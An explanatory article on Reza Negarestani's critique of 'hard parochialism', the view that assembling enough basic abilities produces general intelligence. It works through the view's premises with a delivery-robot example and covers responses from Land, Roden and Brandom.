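# Hard parochialism: the claim that combining enough basic abilities yields general intelligence

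## Where the claim comes from and what it says

Hard parochialism is the view that general intelligence differs only in quantity from the intelligent behaviour common in nature, so building enough basic abilities into a machine and integrating them will produce general intelligence. The name comes from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who rejects the view. He uses the term in an undated lecture, *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, and in the second chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), a book on what it takes to have a mind.

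Negarestani proposes to treat human beings as a toy model of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A toy model is a deliberately simplified model that a theorist can tinker with to see what assumptions went into it. Here, that means working out what a human agent can do, asking what those abilities require, and separating the requirements that any mind would have to meet from the accidents of human life. Near the start of the lecture, Negarestani presents hard parochialism as the wrong way to do this. The book's wording is almost the same. On page 111, in a sentence Vincent Le quotes in his critical review *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Negarestani charges hard parochialists with overemphasizing "the prevalence of intelligent behaviors and their sufficiency for general intelligence".

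Negarestani once worked as a systems engineer and first became known for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), which mixes theory with fiction. By 2018 his main sources were Kant, Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who tie thinking to giving reasons in a shared language. From that background, hard parochialism looks like a mistake about what thinking is, and only secondarily like a poor engineering strategy.

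### The terms, with a robot as the example

A robot that delivers parcels inside an office building could see by using a camera and a program that sorts what is in front of it into doors, people and lifts. It could also navigate by a map that it corrects as it goes, predict where the people in a corridor will be in three seconds, and plan a route to the right desk. These abilities are basic because they are widespread among animals in some form and none of them needs language.

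Negarestani uses *general intelligence* to mean at least all the capacities of a human agent, both theoretical (finding out what is the case) and practical (deciding what to do). An AGI would be an artificial agent, or a group of interacting artificial agents, with those capacities. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which works in a single domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* illustrates narrow AI with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not find its way to city hall, and with self-driving cars, which could not submit a valid chess move even with a board in plain view. The delivery robot is a little less narrow, since it uses several abilities together, but it falls far short of Negarestani's definition. Some of the disagreement comes from how demanding that definition is. A researcher who uses "general intelligence" to mean only good performance over a wide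 range of tasks may think the robot's successors will have it without necessarily contradicting Negarestani.

*Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a mental capacity is what it does, not what it is made of. If seeing is using light to sort and locate things, then a camera and a program can see as truly as an eye and a visual cortex. Negarestani is a functionalist of a sort. Thomas Moynihan, in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), another review of the book, quotes the formula that mind "is only what it does". Hard parochialists need functionalism too, because without it they could not expect an ability copied from an animal to remain the same ability in a machine. So the two sides do not disagree about whether silicon can think. In a published conversation with the editor Robin Mackay at the book's launch, Negarestani said that statistics and computation could capture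 human conceptual behaviour, provided that researchers use different models at different levels of description.

*Sentience* and *sapience* both have other uses. In this literature, sentience means responding reliably to the world, though elsewhere it often means the capacity to feel. The thought experiment at the centre of *Intelligence and Spirit* begins with an automaton that is sentient in this sense. As Le recounts it, the automaton registers a fuzzy grey item that emerges from behind another fuzzy item, approaches a black pattern and makes a noise. A human observer would report a monkey, a bush and a monolith; Negarestani borrowed the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The automaton tracks where things are and the order of events, and it can anticipate and respond according to its preferences. It has no concept of a monkey or of itself. The delivery robot is in much the same position.

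Sapience is judging and acting for reasons. Negarestani's example in the interview is the judgement "this is blue". Anyone who makes it also takes on other judgements, such as that the thing has a colour and that it is not red or white. These connections give the judgement its content, and a person can get it wrong, hear an objection and withdraw it. The robot's program may label every blue door in the building "blue" without error and still do none of this. Negarestani denies that sapience reduces to sentience across the board, and Moynihan connects this with the book's parallel distinction between activity that merely shows a pattern and activity that follows a rule. A robot that always stops at red doors shows a pattern, while a person who stops because red doors are off limits follows a rule that they can also break.

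*Parochial* ordinarily means confined to one's own parish. Negarestani applies it to any conception of intelligence that mistakes something local and accidental for something essential. The mistake may concern a picture of the human, one that ties being human to a particular biological material or to the particular bodily, linguistic and historical conditions that shape our experience. He calls these conditions our transcendental structure. The mistake may also concern a method. In the lecture, he criticizes researchers for stretching techniques that succeed in a narrow domain into accounts of the whole mind. His two examples are the symbol-manipulating programs of older AI and the statistical framework of machine learning.

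The charge of parochialism is odd because its targets often pride themselves on not taking humans as the measure of intelligence. Negarestani replies that anyone who discards what "non-trivially distinguishes the human" will keep the trivial features without noticing. The robot shows how this could happen. Its designers gave it doors, desks and people as its categories and seconds as its timescale because those suit creatures of their own size and speed. They may well regard the result as a neutral example of perception. "Hard" marks a contrast with soft parochialism, his name for modelling general intelligence on the functions of human thought, a step he considers necessary but not sufficient.

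### The four premises

Negarestani sets the view out in a few running sentences and does not number anything. Taken apart, it has four premises.

1. Prevalence: intelligent behaviour is common in nature.
2. Quantity: general intelligence differs from that behaviour only in amount.
3. Abstraction: researchers can identify basic abilities "from below", starting with the simple cases, and realize them artificially.
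4. Sufficiency: integrating enough of these abilities yields general intelligence.

Both sides agree that intelligent behaviours are common. In the interview, Negarestani calls them "prevalent in nature" and puts them at the bottom of a hierarchy, beneath mind (the capacities that give the world an intelligible structure) and intelligence proper (what an agent does with those capacities, including changing them). He also concedes that cognitive science and computer science have found algorithms for many things that people once thought unique to humans. This concession gives the other side some support, because anyone who has seen a series of supposedly human abilities turn out to be pattern recognition has some reason to expect the same of the rest. Negarestani, borrowing from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, describes the real opponent of his own qualitative picture as the view that every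 aspect of mind can be "realized algorithm-by-algorithm". This is a fairer description of the rival position than the lecture's talk of diluted and watered-down concepts.

The claim depends most on the premise that the delivery robot differs from a human agent only in quantity. If that is true, engineers who keep adding abilities and connecting them will eventually reach general intelligence. But if there is a qualitative gap, meaning a difference that more of the same abilities would not close, a robot with ten thousand basic abilities might be only an extraordinarily good delivery robot.

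An engineer working "from below" studies how insects find their way home, isolates the method, puts it into the robot and goes on to the next ability. Negarestani recommends the opposite direction, which he credits to Kant. He would start from a complete accomplishment, such as judging that the corridor is blocked, and ask what must already be in place for anything to make that judgement. This also leads to sensing, memory and the ordering of impressions in time, which the engineer would have found too, but now the whole determines what each must contribute to judgement. The lecture illustrates the point with a toy robot made of Lego. The builder can put the blocks together correctly only because the concept of the robot determines which shapes and colours belong where. Negarestani offers this as a picture of Kant's theory of perception, so it cannot count as an argument about assembling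 abilities, but it does suggest what he thinks a collection of well-made parts would be missing.

The lecture words the sufficiency premise in two ways, saying first that hard parochialists "put together" enough behaviours and then that they must find a way to "integrate" them. Putting abilities together could mean only installing four programs on one machine, while integrating them, or connecting them into one working system, could require much more. In the delivery robot, the planner has to weigh the predictions by their reliability, and the map has to change when the camera detects a new wall. If all such connections are themselves further basic abilities, the premise can still be about quantity alone. If some are of another sort, the hard parochialist has tacitly given up the claim that quantity is enough. This distinction is central to Negarestani's own position. He told Mackay that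 the "mere accumulation" of learning algorithms cannot yield criteria for appraising and revising what one thinks, and that what counts is how the natural processes are "qualitatively integrated". In an e-flux essay, he likewise asks whether one could build an integrated framework in which the capacities for thinking display an "interconnected and generative complexity". His objection is to treating integration as an afterthought, not to integration itself.

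Critics of the view reject different parts of the argument. Showing that learning from past cases is not enough for general intelligence counts against sufficiency only for that one ability, and a larger set could still be enough. Philosophers who hold that reasoning in language differs in kind from responding to the world deny quantity. Whether sufficiency also fails depends on whether combining basic abilities can produce something different in kind from its parts. The thesis that abilities change when an animal or a machine combines them counts against abstraction, since an engineer who copies navigation from an ant may not have copied navigation as it works in a creature that can also discuss the route. It also counts against sufficiency, because the abilities collected separately would no longer be the ones needed. Critics can also object that "enough" has no stated meaning. If so, no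 failed machine could refute sufficiency, because its builders could always reply that they needed a few more abilities.

### What people mistake for enough

Shortly before he introduces the term, Negarestani lists the things that proponents of parochial AGI wrongly take to be sufficient. He puts a "sentient" conception of intelligence first, and then four more specific candidates:

- Inductive information processing, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from observed ones. The robot has found the third-floor corridor crowded at noon on forty working days and expects a crowd on the forty-first.
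- Bayesian inference, a rule for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in.
- Problem-solving, the search for a series of steps that leads from a given situation to a given goal, as when the robot plans its route.
- Emulation of the physical substrate, which means copying the physical organization of the brain in another medium.

Bayesian inference is the only one of these with a formula. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its earlier probability, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to a door being open. Its sensor then reports "closed", which it does 90 per cent of the time when a door is closed and 10 per cent of the time when it is open. The new probability that the door is open is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or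 about 0.31. The calculation assumes that somebody has already supplied the hypothesis that there is a door and that it is either open or closed. A critic will ask where hypotheses come from, and a defender will reply that the same kind of inference, at a higher level, can choose among sets of hypotheses.

Brain emulation fits the label "hard parochialism" badly. Someone who copies an entire human brain does not choose basic abilities to build up from, and does not need to know what those abilities are. If the copy works, it should have whatever the original had, including sapience. Brain emulation shares with the other projects only the sufficiency assumption, which is that a named ability, a set of abilities or, in this case, a physical structure can yield general intelligence without anything further in kind. The lecture's list covers parochial conceptions of AGI in general, so not every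 item on it is a version of hard parochialism.

Negarestani adds that hard parochialists become "heavily invested" in certain doctrines that justify their methods: panpsychism, pancomputationalism and uncritical anti-anthropocentrism. Panpsychism is the view that mind, or something like it, is present throughout nature. If so, prevalence is true from the start, and the difference between a rock and a person seems to be one of degree. Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical process is a computation, which would mean that the robot and its designer are already doing the same sort of thing. Anti-anthropocentrism is the refusal to treat human beings as the centre or the standard. It is uncritical, in his sense, when its adherents never ask which human features are accidents and which are conditions of having a mind at all. The book's objection to panpsychism, in a passage that Le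 quotes, is that a theory on which a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese could have a mind leaves no specific conditions for thinking to meet, and so explains nothing about how thinking comes about.

The work of the writer James Bridle, the subject of The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), is a recent example of the anti-anthropocentric mood. Bridle wants to expand the definition of intelligence, along with "the chorus of minds which manifest it", and suggests that intelligence arises from relationships and is not an innate set of behaviours. Negarestani does not mention Bridle, and wanting to use the word more widely does not commit anyone to building general intelligence out of parts. Conversely, a roboticist can accept all four premises of hard parochialism without having an opinion on whether rocks have an inner life. Refuting panpsychism would remove one motive for hard parochialism but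 would not refute its premises.

### A critic's label

The lecture names no hard parochialist. It refers to "proponents" and "ideologies" but quotes no one. This is a weakness, because a critic who cites no one is free to oversimplify the position. Le does name some related targets. He reads much of the book as a reply to the philosopher Nick Land, though he notes that Negarestani never mentions Land in it. He also says that the appendix on induction criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for modelling superintelligence as an ideal Bayesian predictor. That would make them defenders of one candidate for what is sufficient for general intelligence. It would not show that either accepts the other premises, and Le quotes neither of them accepting those premises.

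Le also uses the label more loosely. In his review, the "hard parochialist" view is that the human reduces to local and contingent conditions, and it leads both to the pessimist's doubt that anyone could build a mind and to the optimist's confidence that it will be easy. Negarestani's lecture defines the term as the optimist's method only, but a few pages later he warns that a model of AGI which confuses accidental human features with necessary ones risks "relapsing into a hard parochialist approach". The definition is the better guide because it states a claim about how to obtain general intelligence, which can be true or false, while the looser use covers anyone whose idea of the human is too narrow.

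Because the four premises are separate, a researcher may accept some and not others. A zoologist can insist on prevalence without having a view about AGI. An engineer can pursue abstraction, copying one animal ability after another, solely to build better robots. Some may accept sufficiency, holding that enough basic abilities, properly combined, will produce general intelligence, but deny quantity because they think the result will differ in kind from anything that went into it. They would build the same machine as a hard parochialist, but the definition does not strictly cover them. Negarestani accepts prevalence and, as a functionalist, has no objection in principle to realizing abilities artificially. He disputes quantity, sufficiency, and the idea that one can specify the abilities from below.

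### What the robot still lacks

Hard parochialists can answer that the robot needs more abilities and better connections between them. It cannot open a jammed door, recognize a voice or learn a new building from a floor plan, but engineers can add these abilities one at a time.

Negarestani answers with a different sort of list. In the lecture, he describes the human, in the sense that matters for AGI, by the abilities to determine and revise oneself, appraise values, decide and act on objective knowledge that one can deepen, and deal deliberately with others, including by negotiation, persuasion, "or even threat and plotting". *Disrobing the Human*, ICA Miami's announcement of his October 2018 seminar, gives a shorter version: perception, objectivity (under which he puts language and judgement) and worldmaking. The robot has a fair share of perception, and it computes another route when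 it finds the corridor blocked. But it cannot ask whether the parcel is worth delivering, or claim that the corridor is blocked, hear a colleague dispute this, and give up the claim because the colleague has the better reason.

A hard parochialist can respond to this objection by adding mechanisms to the robot. With a table of which colours exclude which, it will pass from "blue" to "not red". With a speech module and a procedure for lowering its confidence when a reliable colleague disagrees, it will seem to withdraw its claims. Each time the critic says that something is missing, somebody supplies a mechanism for it. We may not be able to tell from the robot's outward behaviour whether these mechanisms amount to judging or only to a longer list of reliable responses.

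Negarestani's own thought experiment sharpens the difficulty, because he too builds his agent in stages. The automaton that watched the monkey is later named Kanzi, after a bonobo with an aptitude for artificial languages, and Moynihan describes it as climbing towards sapience "with the addition of each working capacity and competency". The additions include devices for making sounds and a community of agents that can already speak. These agents report what they perceive and contradict what Kanzi thinks it perceived, and by learning to answer them Kanzi comes to distinguish how things seem from how they are. A hard parochialist could accept all these additions and maintain that each is a further set of basic abilities, such as telling sounds apart, matching them to situations and predicting what another agent will do next. Negarestani has to show that making a claim and answering for it involves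 something that no set of basic abilities supplies.

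## Hard parochialism, soft parochialism and the sceptic

Whether a machine has to make claims and answer for them depends on what a general intelligence should resemble. Negarestani opens his lecture by asking whether an AGI should mirror human beings or diverge from them, and three positions come out of his answer. They differ on whether people can build general intelligence and what they should model it on.

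| Position | Can anyone build it? | What is the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | No, because mind depends on human biology or on the human form of experience | Human beings as they happen to be |
| Hard parochialist | Yes, by assembling enough basic abilities | Intelligent behaviour wherever it occurs in nature |
| Soft parochialist | Yes, in any material that can do the work | What human thinking does, whatever body or brain does it |

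A sceptic, in the sense used here, holds that mind requires some feature of human beings that no artefact could have. Someone who expects AGI to take another century, or to cost too much, is not a sceptic in this sense. A sceptic who thinks the feature is biological would say that no improvement will make the delivery robot think, because it is not alive. A hard parochialist would keep adding abilities to the robot. A soft parochialist would study what a human courier does in claiming that the corridor is blocked and defending that claim, and would try to build something that does the same. Negarestani calls this functional mirroring. The machine has the functions of human thought, but its structure can differ from ours, for example by having wheels.

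### One picture of the human, inflated or deflated

Negarestani thinks that the sceptic and the proponent of parochial AGI are "two faces of the same coin". Both, he argues, start from a conservative picture of the human as a particular kind of organism, or as a subject with a particular kind of experience. The sceptic inflates this picture into the essence of mind, which makes the notion of general intelligence too demanding for any machine to satisfy. The hard parochialist deflates it. If a human being is only an organism that senses, predicts and adapts, then nature is full of such things, and the notion of general intelligence becomes too thin to pick anything out. Neither describes human beings by what they can do, above all by their ability to revise what they think and what they are.

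An earlier version of the argument, Negarestani's *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), treats essentialist humanism and anti-humanism as the two sides of the coin. The humanist credits us with a fixed essence, which might be a biological structure or a divine endowment, and the anti-humanist uses science, technology or metaphysics to cut that essence down. Negarestani prefaces the text, a summary of his essay "The Labor of the Inhuman", by saying that he now has objections to it, which he leaves for another occasion. He has kept the central comparison, though, in a 2025 polemic quoted by the writer Chatonsky in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*. There, the humanist and the anti-humanist face a single fixed portrait, which the former worships and the latter vandalizes.

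An engineer may have no view of what a human being is, whereas an anti-humanist has one by definition. She might copy how ants find their way home, then how rats learn mazes, and measure progress by the number of tasks her machines complete. When asked what a human being essentially is, she might answer that she has never needed to know. Such an engineer has not deflated any picture of the human, so it is hard to see how her position could originate in one.

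Negarestani could reply that the hard parochialist has a picture without noticing it. According to the lecture, the structure of our own experience constrains how we describe any candidate for general intelligence, whether or not we model the candidate on ourselves. This constraint may well apply to her choice of tasks, but it applies equally to soft parochialists and to Negarestani, so it cannot show that the hard parochialist shares anything special with the sceptic.

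A better reply is to ask what she means by "general". If she means that her machines will one day have all the capacities of a human agent, she implies that those capacities consist of basic abilities suitably combined, which is a view of what humans are. But she may have reached that view by comparing people with animals, and if so, her critics should examine the comparison rather than the supposed origins of her conclusion. If she means only that her machines will do many tasks well, she is not talking about general intelligence in Negarestani's sense.

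Even some avowed posthumanists do not fit the argument. David Roden, a British philosopher, defends the possibility that technology will produce successors to humanity that are no longer human. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) asks whether this possibility presupposes a human essence. In a note in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, he answers that becoming non-human means ceasing to belong to a system of people and technology organized around human beings, not losing an essence. His view therefore assumes no human essence, and the comparison with the coin fits only some of Negarestani's opponents. Even where it fits, it shows only that two views share an assumption, not that the assumption is false.

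### Why functional mirroring is not sufficient

Negarestani holds that builders of AGI need functional mirroring, because an account of human abilities such as judging, deciding and revising gives them a model of what the machine must be able to do. But people base that account on their own case, so it will mix features that any mind needs with others that are peculiar to humans.

The peculiarities come from our transcendental structure. "Transcendental" is Kant's word for what concerns the conditions of experience, as opposed to the things we experience. Negarestani uses it broadly, and his examples include the way a body moves, the nervous system, the logical structure of natural languages, the frameworks within which scientists build theories, and economic and political arrangements. These structures can nest inside and reinforce one another. They also limit what we can find out about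 ourselves, since we use them to study ourselves.

Negarestani's extended example is time. To follow someone across a corridor, the delivery robot must put its impressions in order and keep track of that order. Negarestani treats this as necessary for any agent that responds to a changing world. To humans, time also seems to flow from past to future and the present seems special, and our verbs have tenses. Someone who wants to copy human functions has to decide whether to copy these features as well.

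Negarestani uses the work of the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann to show how easily we mistake such features for facts about the world. Gas released in the corner of a box spreads out and does not return to the corner, although the laws that govern its molecules work equally well in both directions of time. Boltzmann explained this by counting the possible arrangements of the molecules. Far more of them give a spread-out gas than a bunched one, so a bunched gas will very probably spread out, which in thermodynamic terms means that its entropy will rise.

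The difficulty is that the same counting argument also works backwards in time, implying that the gas was probably more spread out earlier too. We therefore need to explain why entropy was so low in the past, not why it rises afterwards. Boltzmann's original derivation obtained a direction by assuming that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide but not afterwards, though nothing in the mechanics justifies this difference. On Negarestani's reading, Boltzmann had brought the direction of his own experience into his description of the molecules. Boltzmann himself came to suspect that time's single direction was "a mere illusion arising from our specially restricted viewpoint". He compared it to the word "down", which picks out a direction at any place on the earth's surface but none in the universe at large.

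Negarestani concludes that an AGI need not experience time as we do. He invites researchers to imagine agents with other kinds of memory, other ways of responding to their surroundings, or languages with other tenses. The physics supports this less than he suggests. Boltzmann also thought that any living being would call "past" the direction in which entropy is lower in its own region. A robot built here would be in the same region as its designers, so it would have the same reason to remember yesterday and plan for tomorrow. The direction of time may therefore be local without being specific to humans. Negarestani partly allows for this, since he accepts that an agent may need temporal concepts for practical purposes, as long as nobody mistakes them for features of reality as a whole. The tenses of English are a better example of something a designer could copy by mistake, and that example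 does not depend on Boltzmann's argument.

Language models are another example. Chatonsky points out that they extract statistical regularities from the products of human thought. Human writing contains valid inferences but also the habits of speakers with human bodies and lifespans, and training a model to predict text does not obviously teach it to separate the two. The model can therefore reproduce accidents of human life even if its designers did not intend to copy them.

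When a soft parochialist makes this mistake, Negarestani calls it a relapse into hard parochialism. The term is odd, because a designer who gives a machine human tenses has gone back to the picture of the human as a bundle of local features without thereby deciding that enough basic abilities add up to general intelligence. "Relapse" suits Le's looser usage, which also covers the sceptic, better than it suits the lecture's own definition.

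### What the toy model is for

Negarestani intends the toy model to catch such mistakes. He observes that every theory rests on assumptions about how to interpret it, which usually stay hidden, especially when the theory works. A toy model lets the theorist see and change these assumptions. A small toy model simplifies one theory, while a big one brings several together, even seemingly incompatible ones such as general relativity and quantum mechanics, and preserves what is distinctive in each. For AGI, he wants a big toy model that draws on physics, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, developmental psychology, linguistics, computer science and the design of multi-agent systems.

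Treating ourselves as a toy model means experimenting with assumptions about our abilities and about the observers who describe them. Suppose a theorist lists tensed speech as a requirement for planning. She can drop that assumption and ask whether an agent that only dated events, with no words for past or future, could still make a plan, keep to it and change its mind. If it could, planning does not require tensed speech.

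Negarestani calls the larger project a critique of transcendental structure. Researchers would first separate the necessary conditions of agency from the contingent ones, then explore how the contingent ones might vary, and finally build mechanisms that enhance or replace them. He describes the critique and the engineering as parallel, overlapping projects, and does not ask AGI researchers to wait until the critique is finished.

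He does not provide a test for telling when the separation has succeeded. Human beings are the only agents we know of with all the capacities on his list, so we have no other case to check our conclusions against. We can imagine other agents, but if he is right, our own transcendental structure also limits what we can imagine. A soft parochialist can therefore discover particular mistakes, as physicists did about time, but can never be sure that none remain.

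### Is language parochial too?

Critics have used this uncertainty to argue against Negarestani. He counts the logical structure of natural languages among the contingent conditions of our experience, yet he also holds that any mind needs language and a community of speakers, because thoughts get their content from public practices of giving reasons. The critics ask why language itself should be necessary if its logical structure is contingent.

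Nick Land, whose philosophy influenced *Cyclonopedia*, gives the most provocative version of the complaint. Le reconstructs it from *Crypto-Current*, a book on Bitcoin that Land published in draft on his blog. Philosophers since Kant have tried to separate reality from appearance, and Land claims that Bitcoin does this better. Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital coin needs protection against being spent twice. The Bitcoin network keeps a public ledger of every transaction, and computers compete to add new entries by solving mathematical problems. A copied coin cannot enter the ledger, so no bank has to vouch for a payment and no one has to persuade anyone else that it is genuine.

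Land infers that exchanging reasons is only one way of telling the real from the false, and a poor one, because people make mistakes and can be corrupted. Le concludes that Negarestani is the one who reduces possible intelligences to "one, parochial instance modelled on human cognition".

Bitcoin is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. The ledger checks whether a payment is valid under rules that people wrote. It will accept a payment from a thief who has copied the owner's secret key, and it cannot assess whether the rules are good. Its abilities are narrower than the delivery robot's. Le has a more serious alternative in connectionism, the approach to mind on which complex behaviour arises from links between simple units, without rules imposed from above. A machine built this way could improve itself without giving or asking for reasons. But the two sides disagree about whether such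 a network could acquire the capacities on Negarestani's list.

According to Le, Negarestani also complains that stories about superintelligence take autonomy, the revision of values and self-improvement for granted, when each requires self-knowledge. Land's answer is that an agent needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, so every goal brings with it a drive towards more intelligence, and a sufficiently reflective AGI would make greater intelligence its real goal. The last step does not follow. Someone who needs money to buy a house does not therefore want money instead of the house. A drive to improve also does not explain how the AGI would tell an improvement from a mere change, which Negarestani thinks requires reasons.

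Roden can make his objection without finding a superior intelligence. He sets out the view he opposes, "anthropologically bounded posthumanism", as an argument. On this view, certain constraints hold for all agents, and any agent that knows it is one can correctly infer that they do. Humans know they are agents, so they can infer that the constraints hold for all other agents. Posthumans would be agents, so they would satisfy the constraints too. Roden finds something like this in Daryl Wennemann's book *Posthuman Personhood*, where being a person involves reflecting on oneself as a member of a community. Posthumans would then be social, and arguably linguistic, however strange their bodies.

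This conclusion limits how strange posthumans could be, although nobody has met one yet. It depends on a doubtful inference from human agency to all agency. People may learn what human agency is like by reflecting on it, but they need a further reason to think that all agency must be like that. Roden's alternative, "unbounded" posthumanism, leaves open how strange posthumans could be until somebody makes or becomes one.

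Roden thinks Brandom makes a powerful case for the bounded view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that something has beliefs and desires if we have to credit it with them to predict what it does. On this view, the delivery robot believes that the corridor is blocked if we have to credit it with that belief to predict its detour. Brandom objects that the robot's belief would derive entirely from the person who interprets it. Interpreters must have beliefs of their own, and he thinks that only creatures who assess one another's reasons can have such beliefs.

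In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden replies that the norms in such accounts depend on how an idealized interpreter, who knew the relevant facts, would construe the creatures' behaviour. The theory then seems to assume the interpreter it was meant to explain. If Roden is right, the theory would not cover a being that no such interpreter could understand, but that would not prove that the being had no mind. Divine Curation's blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) treats the criticism as a real threat and suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel attempt to answer it.

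Mentor (2025), in *Objeto alien, extração infinita, ou das inteligências artificiais*, describes a different suspicion, that Negarestani's universal reason belongs to only some human beings. Mentor reports Elzahra Osman's charge that the project risks bringing back a universalism with colonial roots in the guise of decolonization, and asks who sets the norms and whose ways of reasoning count as legitimate. Negarestani can accept part of this, since he thinks cultural and political structures should be criticized too and that any norm can be revised. But that openness does little to help people whose objections others do not recognize as reasons.

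### Negarestani's reply, and what it leaves standing

Negarestani's main reply to the posthumanists is that they have not said what they are talking about. Le recounts that in the book he criticises Roden by name and compares talk of a radically alien AGI to "apophatic theology", which describes God only by what God is not. If posthumans differ from us in every way we can specify, why call them intelligent? Moynihan quotes his positive thesis, that there is a "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible".

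This challenge is fair, and Roden does not fully meet it. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) asks what an agent is and holds that his position rules out a purely conceptual answer. On his account of disconnection, a robot remains "wide human", or part of the human system, as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist, so our delivery robot is not posthuman. But independence alone does not identify an agent, because even a weed in the car park can exist without anyone having a use for it.

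Negarestani (2025) is openly polemical against Land in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, because he thinks politeness towards a position immune to reasons amounts to complicity. In the passages Chatonsky quotes, he accuses Land of beginning with a hatred of authority and ending by invoking an "Outside" as the final authority, with AI as a verdict that allows no appeal. Negarestani himself uses "the inhuman" to mean a power of revision within human beings. For him, reason consists of practices that make revision meet resistance, such as counterargument, replication and the real possibility of being shown wrong.

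These are good reasons not to defer to a machine that nobody can question, but they do not show that such a machine could not have a mind.

The countercharge works better against some of Negarestani's claims than others. He defines general intelligence to include negotiation and persuasion, so a being that could do neither would lack it, however impressive the being was. Roden's uninterpretable posthumans are therefore not a counterexample. But Negarestani also makes the much stronger claim that nothing could have a mind without language. His definition doesn't support that claim, so Roden is entitled to ask for an argument.

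Land and Roden give the hard parochialist little support for the original claim, since neither shows that enough basic abilities would produce the capacities of a human agent. They offer a different goal, a machine that surpasses us without ever giving a reason for anything. An engineer who adopts that goal can ignore Negarestani's list of human capacities, but she then needs another way to specify which abilities the machine must have and how many would be enough.

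## What it means for a set of abilities to be enough

An engineer can't count the abilities her machine needs until she decides what counts as one ability. She could count navigation as one, or she could separately count the abilities it involves, such as estimating distances, recognizing landmarks and correcting a map. In "Revolution Backwards", an essay in Pasquinelli's *Alleys of Your Mind* (2015), Negarestani argues that theorists who describe mental activities by their functions may discover that one activity is really several, or that several are really one. Because the number of abilities depends on how finely someone divides them, "enough" cannot mean a total that a machine might one day reach.

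It makes more sense to call a set of abilities enough if a machine that had them could, under certain conditions, have general intelligence. People may have very different conditions in mind:

- A collection: the machine has all the abilities, but nothing connects them.
- A fixed algorithm: the machine exercises the abilities in an order that a finite set of instructions determines.
- Any organization: the builders may connect the abilities in any way whatever.
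- Training and a social setting: the machine also learns over time, among other agents who correct it.

Hard parochialism looks plainly false if it means that a mere collection of basic abilities is enough for general intelligence. If it allows the abilities to be organized in any way, most functionalists, including Negarestani, already agree with it.

### A collection of abilities

Suppose someone bolts the chess computer Deep Blue to a self-driving car. The combined machine can play chess and drive, the two abilities that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* contrasts, but it still cannot play on a board in front of its camera, because nothing turns the camera's picture into a chess position. Similarly, the delivery robot might predict that a crowd is about to fill the corridor and still drive into it if the prediction never reaches the program that plans the route.

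In his introduction to the collection, Pasquinelli quotes the novelist Bruce Sterling making this complaint about the technology of 2015. "Siri can talk, but she cannot grip things", Sterling said, and the machines that gripped things could not talk. He thought such pieces did not fit together into "one super thing" and concluded that there would be no Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to far outpace ours. His conclusion does not follow, because engineers can connect parts that nobody has connected yet, and they have since built robots that both talk and grip. But they had to do further work to connect the two abilities, which supports his complaint about mere collections.

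In his e-flux essay, Negarestani uses Sellars's idea of a recipe, which he describes as a set of ingredients, their proportions, and the actions a cook ought to take in given circumstances, in a given order. Someone can have flour, eggs and an oven without having a recipe for a cake. Negarestani accuses some believers in the Singularity of extrapolating hastily from technological achievements that are still disconnected, like ingredients without a recipe.

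The lecture's phrase about "putting together" behaviours could mean that merely collecting abilities is enough for general intelligence. Hardly any roboticist would claim this, and the interpretation makes hard parochialism too easy to refute.

### A fixed algorithm

*Elaborating Abilities* (Brandom 2007), a lecture that became part of the book *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), gives a much more exact account of how exercising some abilities can amount to exercising another. One set of abilities is sufficient for a second if anything with the first set would need only the ability to follow an algorithm in order to exercise the second. Brandom calls this algorithmic elaboration, and his example is that the abilities to multiply and subtract are sufficient for long division.

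A pupil can divide 7,314 by 23 through a series of steps, none of which is itself a division by 23. She starts with 73, because 7 is smaller than 23. She multiplies 23 by 1, 2, 3 and 4, finds that 4 × 23 = 92 is too large, writes down 3, and subtracts 69 from 73 to get 4. She brings down the next digit to make 41. 23 fits into 41 once, so she writes down 1 and subtracts to get 18. She brings down the last digit to make 184, which is exactly 8 × 23, so she writes down 8 and has an answer of 318 with no remainder.

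Besides multiplying and subtracting, the pupil compared numbers, copied digits, kept her place and stopped when the digits ran out. We could get comparison from subtraction if she notices when a number is too large to take away, but the rest has to come from the algorithm or from abilities that Brandom leaves out of his example. She doesn't need to understand division to do any of this, but the person who invented the procedure did. Nobody has yet written down a comparable procedure for judging that a corridor is blocked and defending that judgement.

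Brandom sees algorithmic elaboration as the practical counterpart of logical analysis. Bertrand Russell analysed "the king of France is bald" as the claim that exactly one thing is king of France and that it is bald, using logical words to build a complicated meaning out of simpler ones. An algorithm similarly combines simple abilities into a complicated one. If an engineer can build an ability from simpler ones, she can also analyse it into them. Anyone who thinks that basic abilities and an algorithm are enough for general intelligence is therefore making a claim about what human thinking consists of, even if they care only about machines. Brandom doubts that anyone can analyse language use in this way.

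The algorithm must also let later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The simplest automaton Brandom describes has a single state and consists of a set of pairs, each linking a kind of stimulus to a kind of response. A robot built this way might always stop at red doors and beep at people. An operator could also lead it through a list of actions by presenting the right stimuli. But a fixed list would not be enough for long division, because the number of multiplications the pupil has to try depends on how the earlier ones turn out.

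An automaton with several states can respond to a stimulus by changing state, which changes how it responds next. If the robot has one state for carrying a parcel and another for carrying nothing, it can unload at a desk in the first state and drive past the same desk in the second. If the door is jammed, it can enter a third state in which it looks for another way in. Brandom compares the step from one state to several with philosophy's move from behaviourism, which described minds by their responses to stimuli, to functionalism.

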